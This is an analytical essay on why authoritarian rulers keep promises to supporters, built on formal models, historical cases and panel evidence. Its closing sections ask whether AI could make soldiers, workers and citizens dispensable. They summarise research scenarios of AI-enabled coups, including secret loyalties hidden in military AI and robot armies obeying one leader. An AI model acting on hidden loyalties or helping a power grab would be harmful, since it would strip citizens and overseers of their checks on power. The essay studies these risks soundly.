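# Rulers' promises to supporters they no longer need, and what automation changes

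## How a ruler's promises to supporters are enforced

Authoritarian rule is government by a person or small group whom citizens cannot vote out. Such a ruler depends on officers, police, officials, party leaders and allied notables to keep him in power, and in return they expect money, posts, protection and sometimes a say in policy. Political scientists and economists have written extensively about why a ruler would keep honouring this arrangement, and most of their theories say he does so because cheated supporters could stop helping him or remove him from power. According to these theories, the arrangement lasts only as long as the supporters stay useful or dangerous to him. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers, police and officials might make supporters neither useful nor dangerous, and it is unclear whether a ruler would then keep his promises to them.

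### Why rulers need supporters

A ruler cannot coerce a country alone and has to get others to do it for him. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume observed that an emperor of Rome might drive his subjects "like brute beasts", but had to lead his praetorian guard "like men, by their opinion". The guards had to think that serving him was right, or at least in their interest.

The record of how modern dictators fall supports this. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik (2012) compiled data on every authoritarian leader who lost office by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Of the 303 whose manner of exit is clear, regime insiders (members of the inner circle, the government or the security forces) removed 205, popular uprisings removed 32, and 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize.

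Even the outcome of an uprising can depend on what the ruler's supporters do. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu ordered his security forces to disperse a hostile crowd in Bucharest. Protests spread across the country, and the army refused to keep using force. Within three days Ceauşescu was under arrest, and he was executed after a summary military trial.

### Why no court can enforce the deal

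A company can sue over a broken contract, but a general whose ruler breaks a promise has no one to appeal to, because dictatorships lack any independent authority that could enforce agreements among the people at the top. Svolik treats this as one of the two defining features of dictatorships, the other being that violence is always available to settle a dispute. The ruler and his allies have a reason not to create such an authority. As Boix and Svolik (2009) point out in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, an authority strong enough to guarantee the division of spoils would also check the powers they want to monopolize.

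Economists use the term "commitment problem" for the difficulty of making a promise believable when the person making it will later gain by breaking it. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik 2016) gives several examples. A ruler promises the army money and privileges for putting down a revolt, then withdraws them once the revolt is over. He encourages businesses to invest, then confiscates what they have built. In both cases the other side delivers first, and by the time the ruler has to do his part, he already has what he wanted.

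This hurts the ruler too, because people who expect him to break his promises will not help him. Magaloni (2008) argues in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* that rulers who cannot commit to sparing their loyal friends remain in permanent danger of overthrow. The problem gets worse when a ruler faces fewer limits. Egorov and Sonin (2024), in *Authoritarian Institutions*, describe a dictator whose middle class works half-heartedly because it fears expropriation. He would be richer if its property were safe, but protecting it would require him to give up some power. He fears that the first concession would lead to his removal, so he concedes nothing and everyone stays poorer. A ruler in this position has a reason to want limits he cannot remove, but only while he needs other people's effort.

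No court can enforce a bargain between a ruler and his supporters, so it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each side keeps it out of self-interest. *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980) gives the general rule that a party breaks an agreement if and only if the immediate gain from doing so exceeds the present value of what it expects from continuing.

### The two powers that supporters hold

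Supporters can influence a ruler's decision whether to keep a promise in two ways. They can withdraw their help, so that taxes go uncollected and orders unobeyed, or they can remove the ruler. *Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell, 2023) makes nearly the same distinction, between people punishing a ruler by exit and by revolt.

People who can withhold something a ruler needs often can't depose him, and vice versa. Merchants in medieval Europe had little prospect of deposing a king, but they could hide their wealth from his tax collectors, and many monarchs granted them charters and seats in parliament in return for taxes on trade. A palace guard can threaten a ruler because its members stand next to him with weapons, even though he could replace any of them within a week. Svolik's "established autocrats", such as Stalin in his later years, had grown too strong for their inner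 circle to threaten, but they still needed millions of people to carry out their orders.

Soldiers can usually both suppress an opposition and overthrow the government, so armies demand concessions in return for their restraint. The Honduran military, after bringing a president to power, won complete control over its own budget and senior appointments. By contrast, Tunisia's Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, who had taken office by ousting his predecessor, kept his army small and poorly equipped.

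Supporters become dispensable only once they have lost both the power to hurt the ruler by withdrawing their support and the power to remove him.

### A promise as a repeated game

Suppose the state yields revenue of 1 in every period, and the ruler has promised his supporters 40% of it. He values revenue next period less than revenue now. The discount factor, δ, is the value to him today of one unit of revenue received next period. It lies between 0 and 1, and is near 1 for a patient ruler. In this example, δ is 0.9.

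If the ruler keeps his promise forever, he receives 0.6 now, 0.9 × 0.6 next period, 0.81 × 0.6 in the period after, and so on, which adds up to 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. If he seizes everything and his supporters then remove him, he gets only 1, so he keeps the promise. But if he can seize everything in every period and nobody can stop or punish him, he gets 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so he breaks the promise.

In this game, patience makes a ruler more reliable only if he has something to lose by cheating. If cheating is certain to get him removed, he pays the 40% as long as δ is at least 0.4. If there is no punishment, a more patient ruler gains more from cheating, because he puts a higher value on all the future payments he would save. The gain is 4 when δ is 0.9 and 40 when δ is 0.99.

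Some supporters fall between these extremes because they cannot remove the ruler but can stop working for him. Let r be the share of the revenue he could still raise without them. Cheating brings him 1 now and r in every later period, which is worth 1 + 9r in total. He keeps the 40% promise only if this total is no more than the 6 he gets by keeping it, so r can be at most about 0.56. More generally, the largest share he will go on paying is δ(1 − r).

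| Revenue the ruler could raise without his supporters | Largest share he would keep paying them (δ = 0.9) |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| Half | 45% |
| Four fifths | 18% |
| All | 0% |

As substitutes for the supporters improve, the share that the ruler can credibly promise them shrinks, and it reaches zero only when he can do without them entirely.

This very simple game treats the supporters as one body that notices a breach at once and always responds. Real supporters have to find out that the ruler has cheated one of them and trust each other to react, which is why the economist Roger Myerson's model gives them a court or council where they can share information. The game also makes punishment either certain or impossible, whereas the outcome of most rebellions is uncertain.

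### Sharing power and sharing spoils

Supporters who receive the same rewards can differ in their power to enforce them. Ministers in a dictatorship typically receive a good salary, a house, a car and government contracts to hand out to relatives. A defence minister also deals directly with the officers who command the troops, so he can credibly threaten a coup if the ruler tries to take his perks away.

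Meng and colleagues build their framework on this difference. They define a power-sharing bargain as one that divides the benefits of rule and also shifts power, so that going back on it would hurt the ruler. A payment that leaves the recipient no way to insist on the next one is a spoils transfer. Their clearest example is the oil-rich Arabian Peninsula, where citizens of states such as Saudi Arabia receive well-paid public jobs in return for staying out of political organization. The jobs are valuable but give citizens no leverage over the government. In much earlier research, both kinds of deal counted as power-sharing because researchers looked only at who got what.

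Institutions or weapons can deter a ruler from breaking his promises. Some institutions, such as a legislature or a ruling party, give supporters control over certain decisions, which the ruler must then spend effort to take back. Others rely on a third party such as a court, whose rulings a ruler may hesitate to ignore for fear of scaring off investors. But a ruler who could be trusted to respect a legislature would hardly need one to make his promises believable. Where institutions are weak, he can easily close the legislature, pack the court or dismiss the party's leaders. After Sudan's regime change in 2019, the military promised elections within 39 months, and three years later it was still in charge.

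Third parties are better at enforcing a ruler's promises when they have power of their own. From the 1890s to the 1960s the Democratic Party ran the states of the US South as one-party regimes, but those regimes were subject to the federal government. When the Supreme Court struck down whites-only primaries in 1944, the regimes could not risk disobeying. No higher government can compel a sovereign ruler in this way.

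That leaves coercive enforcement, in which supporters keep the means to fight. Many institutions also depend on it. Svolik notes that China's rules of collective leadership governed the tenures of Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, who led evenly balanced coalitions. The rules had failed to constrain Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping, whose followings were much stronger than anyone else's. Egorov and Sonin record that the government has more recently removed the restrictions on the paramount leader's power.

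Supporters who can use force to defend their share can also use it to take the ruler's. Iraq's Kurds had an autonomy deal with Baghdad and a militia, the Peshmerga, that could retaliate if Baghdad broke it. When wars with the United States weakened the central government, after 1991 and again after 2003, the same militia helped the Kurds gain de facto independence. A calculating ruler therefore shares power only if his supporters can punish him for refusing and are willing to leave him alone if he agrees. He must also find rule on those terms worth having, and some rulers may prefer a shorter reign with more of the proceeds. Meng and colleagues see little reason for a ruler to share power if marginalizing a challenger "carries no discernible penalty."

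### The selectorate model

One of the best-known theories of political survival, set out in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002), contains no power-sharing in this sense. It describes any political system by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate (S) is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition (W) is the smallest group whose support the leader needs. In each round, a challenger tries to lure away enough of the coalition to take over, and the leader pays to prevent it.

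The best way for a leader to reward her coalition depends on its size. Suppose she has $1,000, and spending all of it on a public good would be worth $20 to each person in the country. If her coalition has 10 members, she can give each of them $100, which they prefer to the public good. If it has 100 members, she can give each of them only $10, so they prefer the public good.

How much the leader has to pay her supporters depends on the challenger's own commitment problem. He needs defectors to win office but not to hold it, and once in power he will rebuild his coalition from the people closest to him in friendship or ideology. A defector's chance of being among them is W/S. Gehlbach and colleagues work out a one-period version in which only private payments matter. With revenue R, the leader keeps everyone loyal by paying each member R/S, and keeps R(1 − W/S) for herself. Suppose revenue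 is again $1,000, with a coalition (W) of 10 and a selectorate (S) of 1,000. The challenger can offer each member $100, but a defector has only a 1% chance of receiving it, so the offer is worth $1. The leader therefore pays each member $1, or $10 in total, and keeps $990.

Meng and colleagues class these payments as spoils transfers, because nothing a leader does in one round limits her in the next, and coalition members gain no means of stopping her from dropping them later. The mathematics supports this classification, since Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues look for equilibria in which players respond only to the present situation, so nobody punishes an old breach. Members could defect today, but that leverage comes from the leader's need for W backers, not from her promises. In the one-period version, the total paid out is R × W/S, which shrinks towards zero as W does.

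### What could hold a ruler to his word

When a ruler keeps a bargain with supporters, it is hard to tell why. Meng and colleagues accept that rules can become so familiar that everyone follows them as a matter of course. But if the ruler keeps the bargain for fear of a coup, no coup takes place, so observers see the same thing in both cases. They can tell the two apart only when the threat of a coup disappears.

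If automation left supporters unable to remove the ruler or withhold anything he needs, a ruler who had kept his promises to them only because they could punish him would have no reason to continue. He might still keep them to protect his reputation, since other people whose cooperation he wants would draw conclusions from how he treated these supporters. Norms or law might also bind him, either because others would react to a breach or because he has come to accept the rule as his own. Or his values might lead him to keep his word even when nobody could punish him for breaking it, because he cares about the people concerned or about being someone who keeps promises.

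## The view that promises fail when supporters cannot punish

Boix and Svolik state this view most explicitly, in a model they published in 2013 after circulating a working version in 2009. They argue that a ruler shares power only while his supporters could credibly rebel if he stopped, and that parties, legislatures and advisory councils cannot replace that threat. The model represents the threat as a number, so one can lower it step by step and see how much of a promise the ruler still keeps.

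### The ruler's own share of power

Political power in the model adds up to 1. The ruler controls a share λ of it, and the rest belongs to many notables who each have some local influence. Governing takes a share κ, which is more than half. A ruler with less than κ has to recruit supporters from the notables to make up the difference, and he recruits only as many as he needs.

Suppose governing takes 0.6 of all power and the ruler has 0.2 of his own. He recruits supporters who hold 0.4 between them, and the notables left outside hold the remaining 0.4. The outsiders would need another 0.2 to govern without him, so half of his supporters would have to change sides. In general, if governing takes a share κ and the ruler holds λ, the fraction of supporters who must rebel is (2κ − 1)/(κ − λ). A ruler with more power of his own needs fewer supporters, but a larger fraction of them would have to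 rebel: two thirds if he holds 0.3, and all of them if he holds 0.4.

Boix and Svolik mention that a ruler can gain power of his own from a foreign patron's backing or from a single, easily controlled natural resource, whose proceeds can pay subordinates to do what allies used to do. Machines that did the work of soldiers would be another source.

### How supporters decide whether to rebel

No supporter wants to rebel alone. A loyal supporter collects his usual pay if the ruler survives and gets nothing if the ruler falls. A rebel receives what the challenger has offered, minus a punishment if the rebellion fails. When everyone knows exactly what the offer is worth, two outcomes are often possible. Either all the supporters rebel because each expects the others to, or they all stay loyal because each expects the others to stay loyal.

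Boix and Svolik doubt that expectations alone determine whether supporters rebel when the stakes are so high. In the 2009 version, they add the realistic assumption that plotters have to talk in secret, so each supporter hears about the offer through a separate channel and forms a slightly different estimate of its value. These small differences are enough to leave a single equilibrium, in which each supporter rebels if his estimate is above a certain threshold.

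A supporter whose estimate of the offer falls exactly on the threshold cannot tell whether the others have higher or lower estimates. The mathematics implies that he should treat every possible turnout as equally likely. If a fraction ρ of the supporters must rebel for the rebellion to succeed, he puts the chance of failure at ρ. Staying loyal is worth ρb to him, where b is his pay, because he receives it only if the rebellion fails. Joining is worth s − ρr, where s is his estimate and r is the punishment if the rebellion fails. He is indifferent at the threshold, so s = ρ(b + r).

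So a challenger has to offer more when the ruler pays well or punishes harshly, or when more people have to take part. A ruler who cheats his supporters sets b to zero, which lowers the threshold to ρr.

Suppose the punishment is worth 2 and the challenger's offer is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 2. The chance that cheated supporters succeed in removing the ruler, φ, then depends only on how many of them must act:

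| Ruler's own share of power | Share his supporters hold | Fraction of them who must rebel | Chance that they remove him (φ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | Half | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Two thirds | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | All | 0% |

A milder punishment would raise φ in every row. But above 0.4 the punishment makes no difference, because the outsiders and all the supporters together hold less than the 0.6 needed to govern.

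### The condition for keeping the promise

The ruler has promised his supporters a share β of the benefits of rule. These benefits are worth 1 in a good period, which comes with probability π, and nothing in a crisis. V is the value to the ruler of continuing to rule from the next period on, and δ is his discount factor.

If he keeps his promise in a good period, he gets 1 − β now and a future worth δV. If he cheats, he takes the whole 1, but with probability φ his supporters remove him and he loses both the money and the future. He keeps the promise if

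1 − β + δV ≥ (1 − φ)(1 + δV).

Multiplying out and cancelling gives φ(1 + δV) ≥ β. The left side is what the ruler can expect to lose through rebellion, and the right side is what he saves by not paying.

The value of V depends on what the supporters can see. The ruler knows how much revenue came in, and they don't. When he tells them that there is nothing to share, he may be describing a real crisis or pocketing their money. They cannot tell which, so to deter lying they have to threaten rebellion every time he fails to pay. An honest ruler then risks his office in every crisis:

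V = π(1 − β + δV) + (1 − π)(1 − φ)δV.

Boix and Svolik see this as the problem that institutions solve. A council or legislature that regularly reviews the accounts lets supporters check the ruler's story, so they no longer have to threaten him over a genuine shortfall. This makes continued rule safer and raises V to π(1 − β)/(1 − δ).

Suppose a ruler has promised half the benefits (β = 0.5), 80% of periods are good, cheated supporters have a 20% chance of removing him, and his discount factor is 0.8. Without a council, V is about 1.72. Keeping the promise is worth 1.88 and breaking it 1.90, so he breaks it. With a council, V is 2. Keeping the promise is worth 2.10 and breaking it 2.08, so he keeps it, though only just.

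The same calculation gives the least patience a ruler needs in order to keep this promise:

| Chance that cheated supporters remove him (φ) | Smallest δ without institutions | Smallest δ with institutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 0 | No δ is high enough | No δ is high enough |

If φ were 0.5 or more, even a ruler who cared nothing about the future would pay, because cheating would risk at least as much of today's money as it saved. The lower φ is, the more he has to care about staying in office for the risk of losing it to deter him.

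Institutions make only a small difference to these thresholds, partly because crises are rare in the example. If 40% of periods were crises, the smallest δ at φ = 0.2 would be 0.89 without institutions and 0.83 with them. A council also removes an honest ruler's risk of being overthrown. Without one, that risk is 4% in every period at φ = 0.2, because a crisis may occur and his supporters may not believe him.

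These thresholds come from the published condition. In the 2009 version, a ruler who fell to a rebellion still enjoyed what he had seized that period, which makes cheating more attractive. With institutions and strong supporters (φ = 0.4), he would need a δ of 0.76, twice as high as in the table. If supporters were weak (φ = 0.1), he would need 0.93, which is hardly different from 0.91.

### When the threat reaches zero

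At φ = 0 the condition becomes 1 − β + δV ≥ 1 + δV, which is false for any positive β. The ruler gains β by cheating and loses nothing, however patient he is and whatever council he has set up. This is the limit of Boix and Svolik's condition as the chance of a successful rebellion goes to zero, though they do not state it as a result.

If the two sides can renegotiate, the share the ruler can credibly promise falls gradually towards that limit. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a council, the largest such share is about 67% when φ is 0.2, 48% when it is 0.1 and 8% when it is 0.01. If renegotiation fails, the ruler cheats in every period. His supporters stay only until a better challenger appears, so Boix and Svolik expect such regimes to change leaders often. These changes also depend on supporters still being able to remove a leader.

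They treat a ruler strong enough to govern alone, with λ above κ, as a separate case. Such a ruler does not need supporters, so he does not have to share anything with them. They give Stalin and Rafael Trujillo, the dictator of the Dominican Republic from 1930, as possible examples. Trujillo is an uncertain one, because conspirators who included some of his own officers shot him dead in 1961. Even a ruler who dominates everyone around him may face a φ somewhat above zero.

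The model also leaves out a range between these cases. When governing takes 0.6, supporters can no longer install a rival once the ruler's own share passes 0.4, but he still cannot govern without them until it reaches 0.6. Boix and Svolik exclude this range by assuming that a coalition without the ruler is always possible. Applied to this range, with φ at zero, their condition would imply that the ruler stops paying. Yet he would still need his supporters, and they could stop working for him. The range matters because a ruler whose position is improving would pass through it. He would be in it from the time his supporters could no longer replace him until he could govern without them.

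### Why councils and parties depend on the threat

In the example above, a ruler with a discount factor of 0.8 kept his promise because he had a council. Suppose his position improves and φ falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Keeping the promise is still worth 2.10, but breaking it is now worth 2.34. The council can still meet, and its members can see from the accounts that he has cheated them, but they no longer have enough power to make him keep his promise.

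The history of the Soviet Politburo, the Communist Party's main decision-making body, fits this account. From 1919 until the purges of 1936–38, it discussed and made the key decisions and generally followed its own rules on membership and agenda. By the end of the purges, Stalin's colleagues could no longer have unseated him by rebelling. The formal rules hardly changed, but Stalin now decided matters with four to eight others he picked himself, often late at night and without any record.

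Two later shifts in the balance of power strengthen the case. The demands of the Second World War gave Stalin's associates back some of their independence, and after the war he attacked several of them. Between 1950 and 1952, his health declined and he was often away from Moscow. The others met without him about forty times a year and set up committees with clear rules and portfolios, which became the basis for collective leadership after his death in 1953. When its members later suspected that Nikita Khrushchev was planning to eliminate some of them, they tried to remove him in 1957 but failed. This evidence is mostly about who had a say in decisions, and less about whether rulers kept providing money and privileges.

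Boix and Svolik use Mexico to show that a power-sharing arrangement can last when power is fairly evenly spread. Mexico had more than fifty presidents in the four decades after independence in 1821. In the late 1920s, after the assassination of Álvaro Obregón, power was fairly evenly spread and no strongman was left who could easily seize the presidency. Plutarco Elías Calles barred the top generals from running for president and brought the main political parties into a single national party in 1929. About a quarter of the army revolted. Calles crushed the revolt, which was the last insurrection of its kind. By 1934 the party's rules governed the choice of leaders, and presidents could not build a permanent following that might have overturned the arrangement.

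A ruler's strength on taking office may also matter. Meng and colleagues contrast Ahmadou Ahidjo, who became Cameroon's first president without broad support and had to share power to avoid a coup, with Félix Houphouët-Boigny of Côte d'Ivoire, whose standing as a founding father left other elites too weak to insist on limits. In *Accessing the State*, Meng argues that institutions bind a leader only when they give other elites access to the state, because that access makes them potential challengers. On this account, a seat in parliament protects its holder to the extent that it comes with resources he could use against the ruler.

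A simpler model, which Gehlbach and colleagues adapt from Myerson's work, gives a similar result without any rebellion. A leader relies on two notables to defend him against a challenge in each of two periods. He survives if both help, falls if neither does, and survives with probability p if only one does. A council lets each notable see whether the leader has paid the other. Suppose helping costs a notable 1, and the leader's survival is worth 1.25 to each notable and 2 to the leader. If p is below 0.625, losing either notable is too risky for the leader, so he pays both, with or without a council. If p is above 0.8, each notable would rather help than see him fall, whatever he has done, so neither can credibly threaten to stop helping. The council makes a difference only when p is between 0.625 and 0.8.

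In this version, supporters can punish a leader only by stopping work. This also fails against a very strong leader, but in this case because the supporters want him to survive. If they had no stake in his survival, they would have no reason to help a leader who had cheated them, and he would still have to pay for help he needed.

### Evidence from dictatorships between 1950 and 1999

Boix and Svolik also tested the theory on panel data from 1950 to 1999, examining when dictatorships set up legislatures and when existing legislatures lasted. Most dictatorships in this period had a legislature, and the proportion fell below 60% only in the mid-1970s.

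Nobody can directly measure how power is divided between a ruler and his supporters, so the study used three proxies. The first was export concentration, an index that runs from about 0.05 for a highly diversified economy to 1 for a country that exports a single product. An economy that depends on one product is easier for a ruler to control, so he should need fewer allies. The second was whether oil made up at least a third of exports. The third was the end of the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union withdrew support from many of the dictators they had backed, which should have made those dictators more dependent on allies at home.

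As predicted, dictators were less likely to set up a legislature when their country's exports were more concentrated. The 2009 estimates put the chance in any given year at about 1 in 8 in a diversified economy (an index of 0.2) and 1 in 28 in a country that exported only one product. The end of the Cold War roughly doubled the yearly chance in single-product economies, from 3.6% to 6.9%, and raised it from 17% to 26% in the most diversified ones. It also made existing legislatures more likely to last, although the estimates for both effects became less consistent once the statistical model accounted for how each dictator had come to power.

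Boix and Svolik found no statistically significant association for oil. This fits poorly with the theory, because their own extreme example of wealth that frees a ruler from needing allies is a natural resource that is concentrated in one place and easy for him to extract. Their yes-or-no measure may be too crude, since it puts a country whose exports are one-third oil in the same category as one that exports nothing else.

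The Cold War result has other possible explanations. After 1990, Western governments that had tolerated single-party allies began pressing them to hold multiparty elections. A dictator who opened a parliament to please foreign donors had not necessarily become weaker relative to his own generals. Export concentration is a better proxy in this respect, but it is also correlated with factors, such as a small business class, that could affect whether a country has a legislature.

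Dictators with legislatures also stayed in office longer, for 8.5 years on average against 6.1 years for those without. Dictators without legislatures were about three times as likely to lose office through a coup or revolt. After controlling for income, growth, type of regime and other differences, Boix and Svolik estimate that having a legislature cut the risk of a coup to about an eighth. They are more cautious about revolts, because their two samples contained only 17 and 26 revolts.

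An effect that large fits Boix and Svolik's claim that institutions prevent rebellions caused by suspicion. But the legislature may be a result of the regime's stability rather than a cause of it. *The Institutional Turn in Comparative Authoritarianism* (2013), a review of three books on ruling parties, describes two theoretical perspectives in which authoritarian institutions merely reflect deeper political, social or economic relations. A ruler whose important supporters were already content might face few coups and also see no harm in a parliament. This criticism mainly casts doubt on how much the institutions add. It does less damage to the idea that power relations come first, since Boix and Svolik say that institutions survive only where the balance of power allows.

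The panel is at best indirect evidence of what a ruler would do with supporters who cannot hurt him. It records whether a country had an elected legislature, but a legislature can continue to exist after it stops constraining anyone, as the Politburo did. It also does not track whether rulers kept particular promises of money, jobs or protection. Most importantly, the proxies identify countries where the ruler probably needed fewer allies, but they do not show whether his remaining allies had become powerless. The results are consistent with power-sharing becoming rarer as rulers grow stronger, but they cannot establish what happens at φ = 0.

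### What the model assumes about rulers

The main objection to using the model this way is that its result at φ = 0 follows directly from its assumptions that rebellion is the only sanction and that the ruler cares only about his share of the benefits. The model includes no other reason for keeping a promise, so it can show that fear of rebellion would no longer protect supporters, but not that other reasons would fail.

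One such reason is that the ruler may need his supporters' skills. Shih, Zhang and Liu, in *Threats and Political Instability in Authoritarian Regimes*, model a ruler and a lieutenant with different skills in a country that faces repeated crises of different kinds. One might be good at fighting foreign enemies and the other at finding domestic ones. Each crisis the lieutenant resolves adds to his following, so he gradually becomes dangerous. In a model based only on fear, one of them would eventually attack the other. Here, a lieutenant strong enough to take over may hold back because he will need the ruler in the next crisis, and the ruler may spare him for the same reason. Shih and colleagues find that such regimes can be quite stable with hardly any institutional guarantees, and that high pay for the lieutenant is neither necessary nor sufficient for this stability.

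Their result means that some bargains could survive a φ of zero, but it gives little reason to expect this of bargains with supporters whose skills the ruler no longer needs. In their model, the ruler purges a lieutenant as soon as the lieutenant proves incompetent, because a new appointee might be better. Members of a ruling group may also spare a colleague for fear of being next, as in a model of juntas by Daron Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, but that restraint again depends on people who have some power.

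The supporters in Boix and Svolik's model also ignore the past, responding only to what the ruler reports and pays in the current period and to any offer from a challenger. If he cheats and survives the rebellion, he replaces the rebels with other notables, who accept the same promise even though he has just broken it. Boix and Svolik chose this assumption because it demands the least coordination from supporters. It is reasonable for that purpose, but it also rules out reputation. New recruits who remembered how their predecessors were treated might refuse to serve or demand payment in advance, and the ruler would then have a reason to keep his word that does not appear in the condition.

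This view assumes a narrower set of motives for rulers than researchers in the field generally do. Gehlbach and colleagues describe autocrats as wanting survival in office, ideological goals and money, much as democratic politicians do. Egorov and Sonin (2026) leave emotions, religion, culture and psychology out of their survey, *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, but caution that this does not mean they are unimportant. Such motives need not favour supporters. Meng and colleagues point out that a ruler who believes in his own ethnic group's right to dominate may refuse to share power even when refusing leads to a damaging civil war.

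It is still useful to study a ruler who cares only about revenue, because supporters usually cannot be sure of a ruler's motives. Those motives can also change, and a successor may have different ones. A bargain that would hold even with a selfish ruler is therefore worth more to supporters than one that depends on the ruler's character.

Adding a term to the condition gives an idea of how strong another motive would have to be. Suppose that breaking his word reduces the ruler's payoff by k, in the same units as the benefits of rule, because he would lose other people's trust or think less of himself. At φ = 0, keeping the promise is worth 1 − β + δV and breaking it is worth 1 − k + δV, so he keeps it if k is at least as large as β. A ruler who has promised away half the benefits of rule would need a very strong motive, but a mild preference for keeping his word would be enough if he has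 promised his former officers pensions that cost 1% of revenue.

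## The view that AI will make supporters dispensable, and how far it holds

Boix and Svolik worked out how a ruler's promise weakens as his supporters lose the power to remove him. In 2025 several researchers argued that AI could take away both that power and people's power to withhold their work. They differ over who would become dispensable, and some of their claims depend on far more automation than others.

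### Coup partners, workers and citizens

Anyone who wants to seize a country by force has to persuade soldiers to help. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) that advanced AI would end this need, because a political or military leader could replace human staff with AI systems loyal to one person. They are describing AI that is better than top human experts at planning, hacking and weapons design, and robots that can do all of a soldier's work.

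A leader could get such a force in several ways. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, which gives him a respectable reason to ask that military AI systems obey him. In one of their scenarios, developers train robot soldiers to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which takes priority when the two conflict. A company executive could hide a secret loyalty in AI systems that the military later buys. An official with sole access to the best hacking tools could take control of robots already in service.

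After a coup, they argue, a leader who came to power with human help could replace "all humans, including their closest allies, with loyal AI systems." In the selectorate model, defectors have little reason to trust a challenger's promises because he will probably build his lasting coalition from other people. A challenger with an automated army might need no coalition at all, so anything his partners received afterwards would depend on his goodwill.

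In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that states and companies invest in people either because they bring in taxes and profits or because they can affect who holds power. Technology companies, for example, give programmers high pay and free meals because they compete for scarce skills. If AI did workers' jobs more cheaply, states and companies would have less reason to pay wages or fund schools and roads. Drago and Laine accept that most parents would still want human teachers, but they doubt that anyone would have a reason to fund the schools.

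Drago and Laine compare this to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their people, although oil states have treated their citizens very differently from one another. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies came to supply shares as large as oil's, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that governments were becoming less dependent on workers. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil can run out and still takes people to extract.

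Drago and Laine acknowledge that citizens can still win concessions by threatening to revolt. But they think a government that gave way could return to repression later, and they expect surveillance and cheap autonomous drones to make revolt far less dangerous to the government. Citizens would then face the same commitment problem as a general whose ruler promises him money during a crisis.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that states serve their citizens largely because they depend on them for taxes, labour, military service and compliance with the law. This dependence could end without anyone planning to seize power. Governments would automate to keep up with rival states, to save money, and because AI systems they can control do not take bribes or build followings. Elections might continue, but a government would lose less by reducing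 voters' power. In the most extreme version, AI systems run so much of the state that politicians lose control of it and the ruler becomes dispensable too.

Some historical evidence supports the idea that rulers gave people rights because they needed those people. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviews research on why elites extended the vote and finds that they often did so when they needed mass armies and educated workers. Most universal suffrage laws in Europe date from around major wars. Fear of an armed population seems to have mattered less, since countries with many privately owned guns are not noticeably more democratic. This suggests that citizens gained more from being able to withhold their service than from being able to revolt, and automation would make withholding it less effective. The evidence on education is weaker. Von Knebel notes that the gains from schooling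 took decades to arrive and were spread too widely to give any one factory owner much reason to support it.

A ruler would need very different amounts of automation to do without coup partners, workers or citizens. To do without coup partners, he needs only enough automated force to hold the capital and deter the rest of the army. To do without workers, he needs machines that produce most of the country's taxable income. To do without citizens altogether, he would also need machines to police and administer the country. A ruler could therefore stop needing his generals long before he stopped needing taxpayers. As of late 2026, machines do part of the work of armies, police and officials, but rulers still rely on people for the tasks that matter most to their survival.

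### Armies

Soldiers who refuse orders have ended several attempts to take or keep power. The Romanian army brought down Ceauşescu in 1989 by refusing to go on using force. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet leadership detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and planned to have special forces storm the Russian parliament building. The commanders refused to attack, and the coup collapsed within three days.

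The expectation of refusal probably prevents many more attempts. Davidson and colleagues say military coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. This protection is hard to measure because nobody can count the coups that would-be plotters never tried.

Armies are automating quickly. Russia and Ukraine both use large numbers of drones in their war. In June 2026, President Donald Trump directed the US military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which he presented as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

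The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November under which the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027 and a commander should be nominated by 7 January. The command would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star general or admiral. It needs authorization from Congress, but the officials who wrote the memo noted that the defense secretary could delegate existing powers to it if Congress did not act. Its stated purpose is to supply cheap unmanned weapons in large numbers and win "the cost exchange" with an enemy.

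The individual services are reorganizing too. Scanlon (2026), in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*, reports that a memo of 1 October ordered the army to set up a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, report that Hegseth has said each service will have its own component of the new joint command.

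These plans create new jobs for soldiers. The November memo set a 4 December deadline for instructing the services on robotics career fields, and Hegseth spoke in September of career paths for "a new generation of autonomous warfighters." People will still have to launch, repair and supply the machines and decide where to send them, and any of these people could refuse to take part in a coup. But if one operator can control many drones, a ruler needs fewer people to cooperate for the same amount of force.

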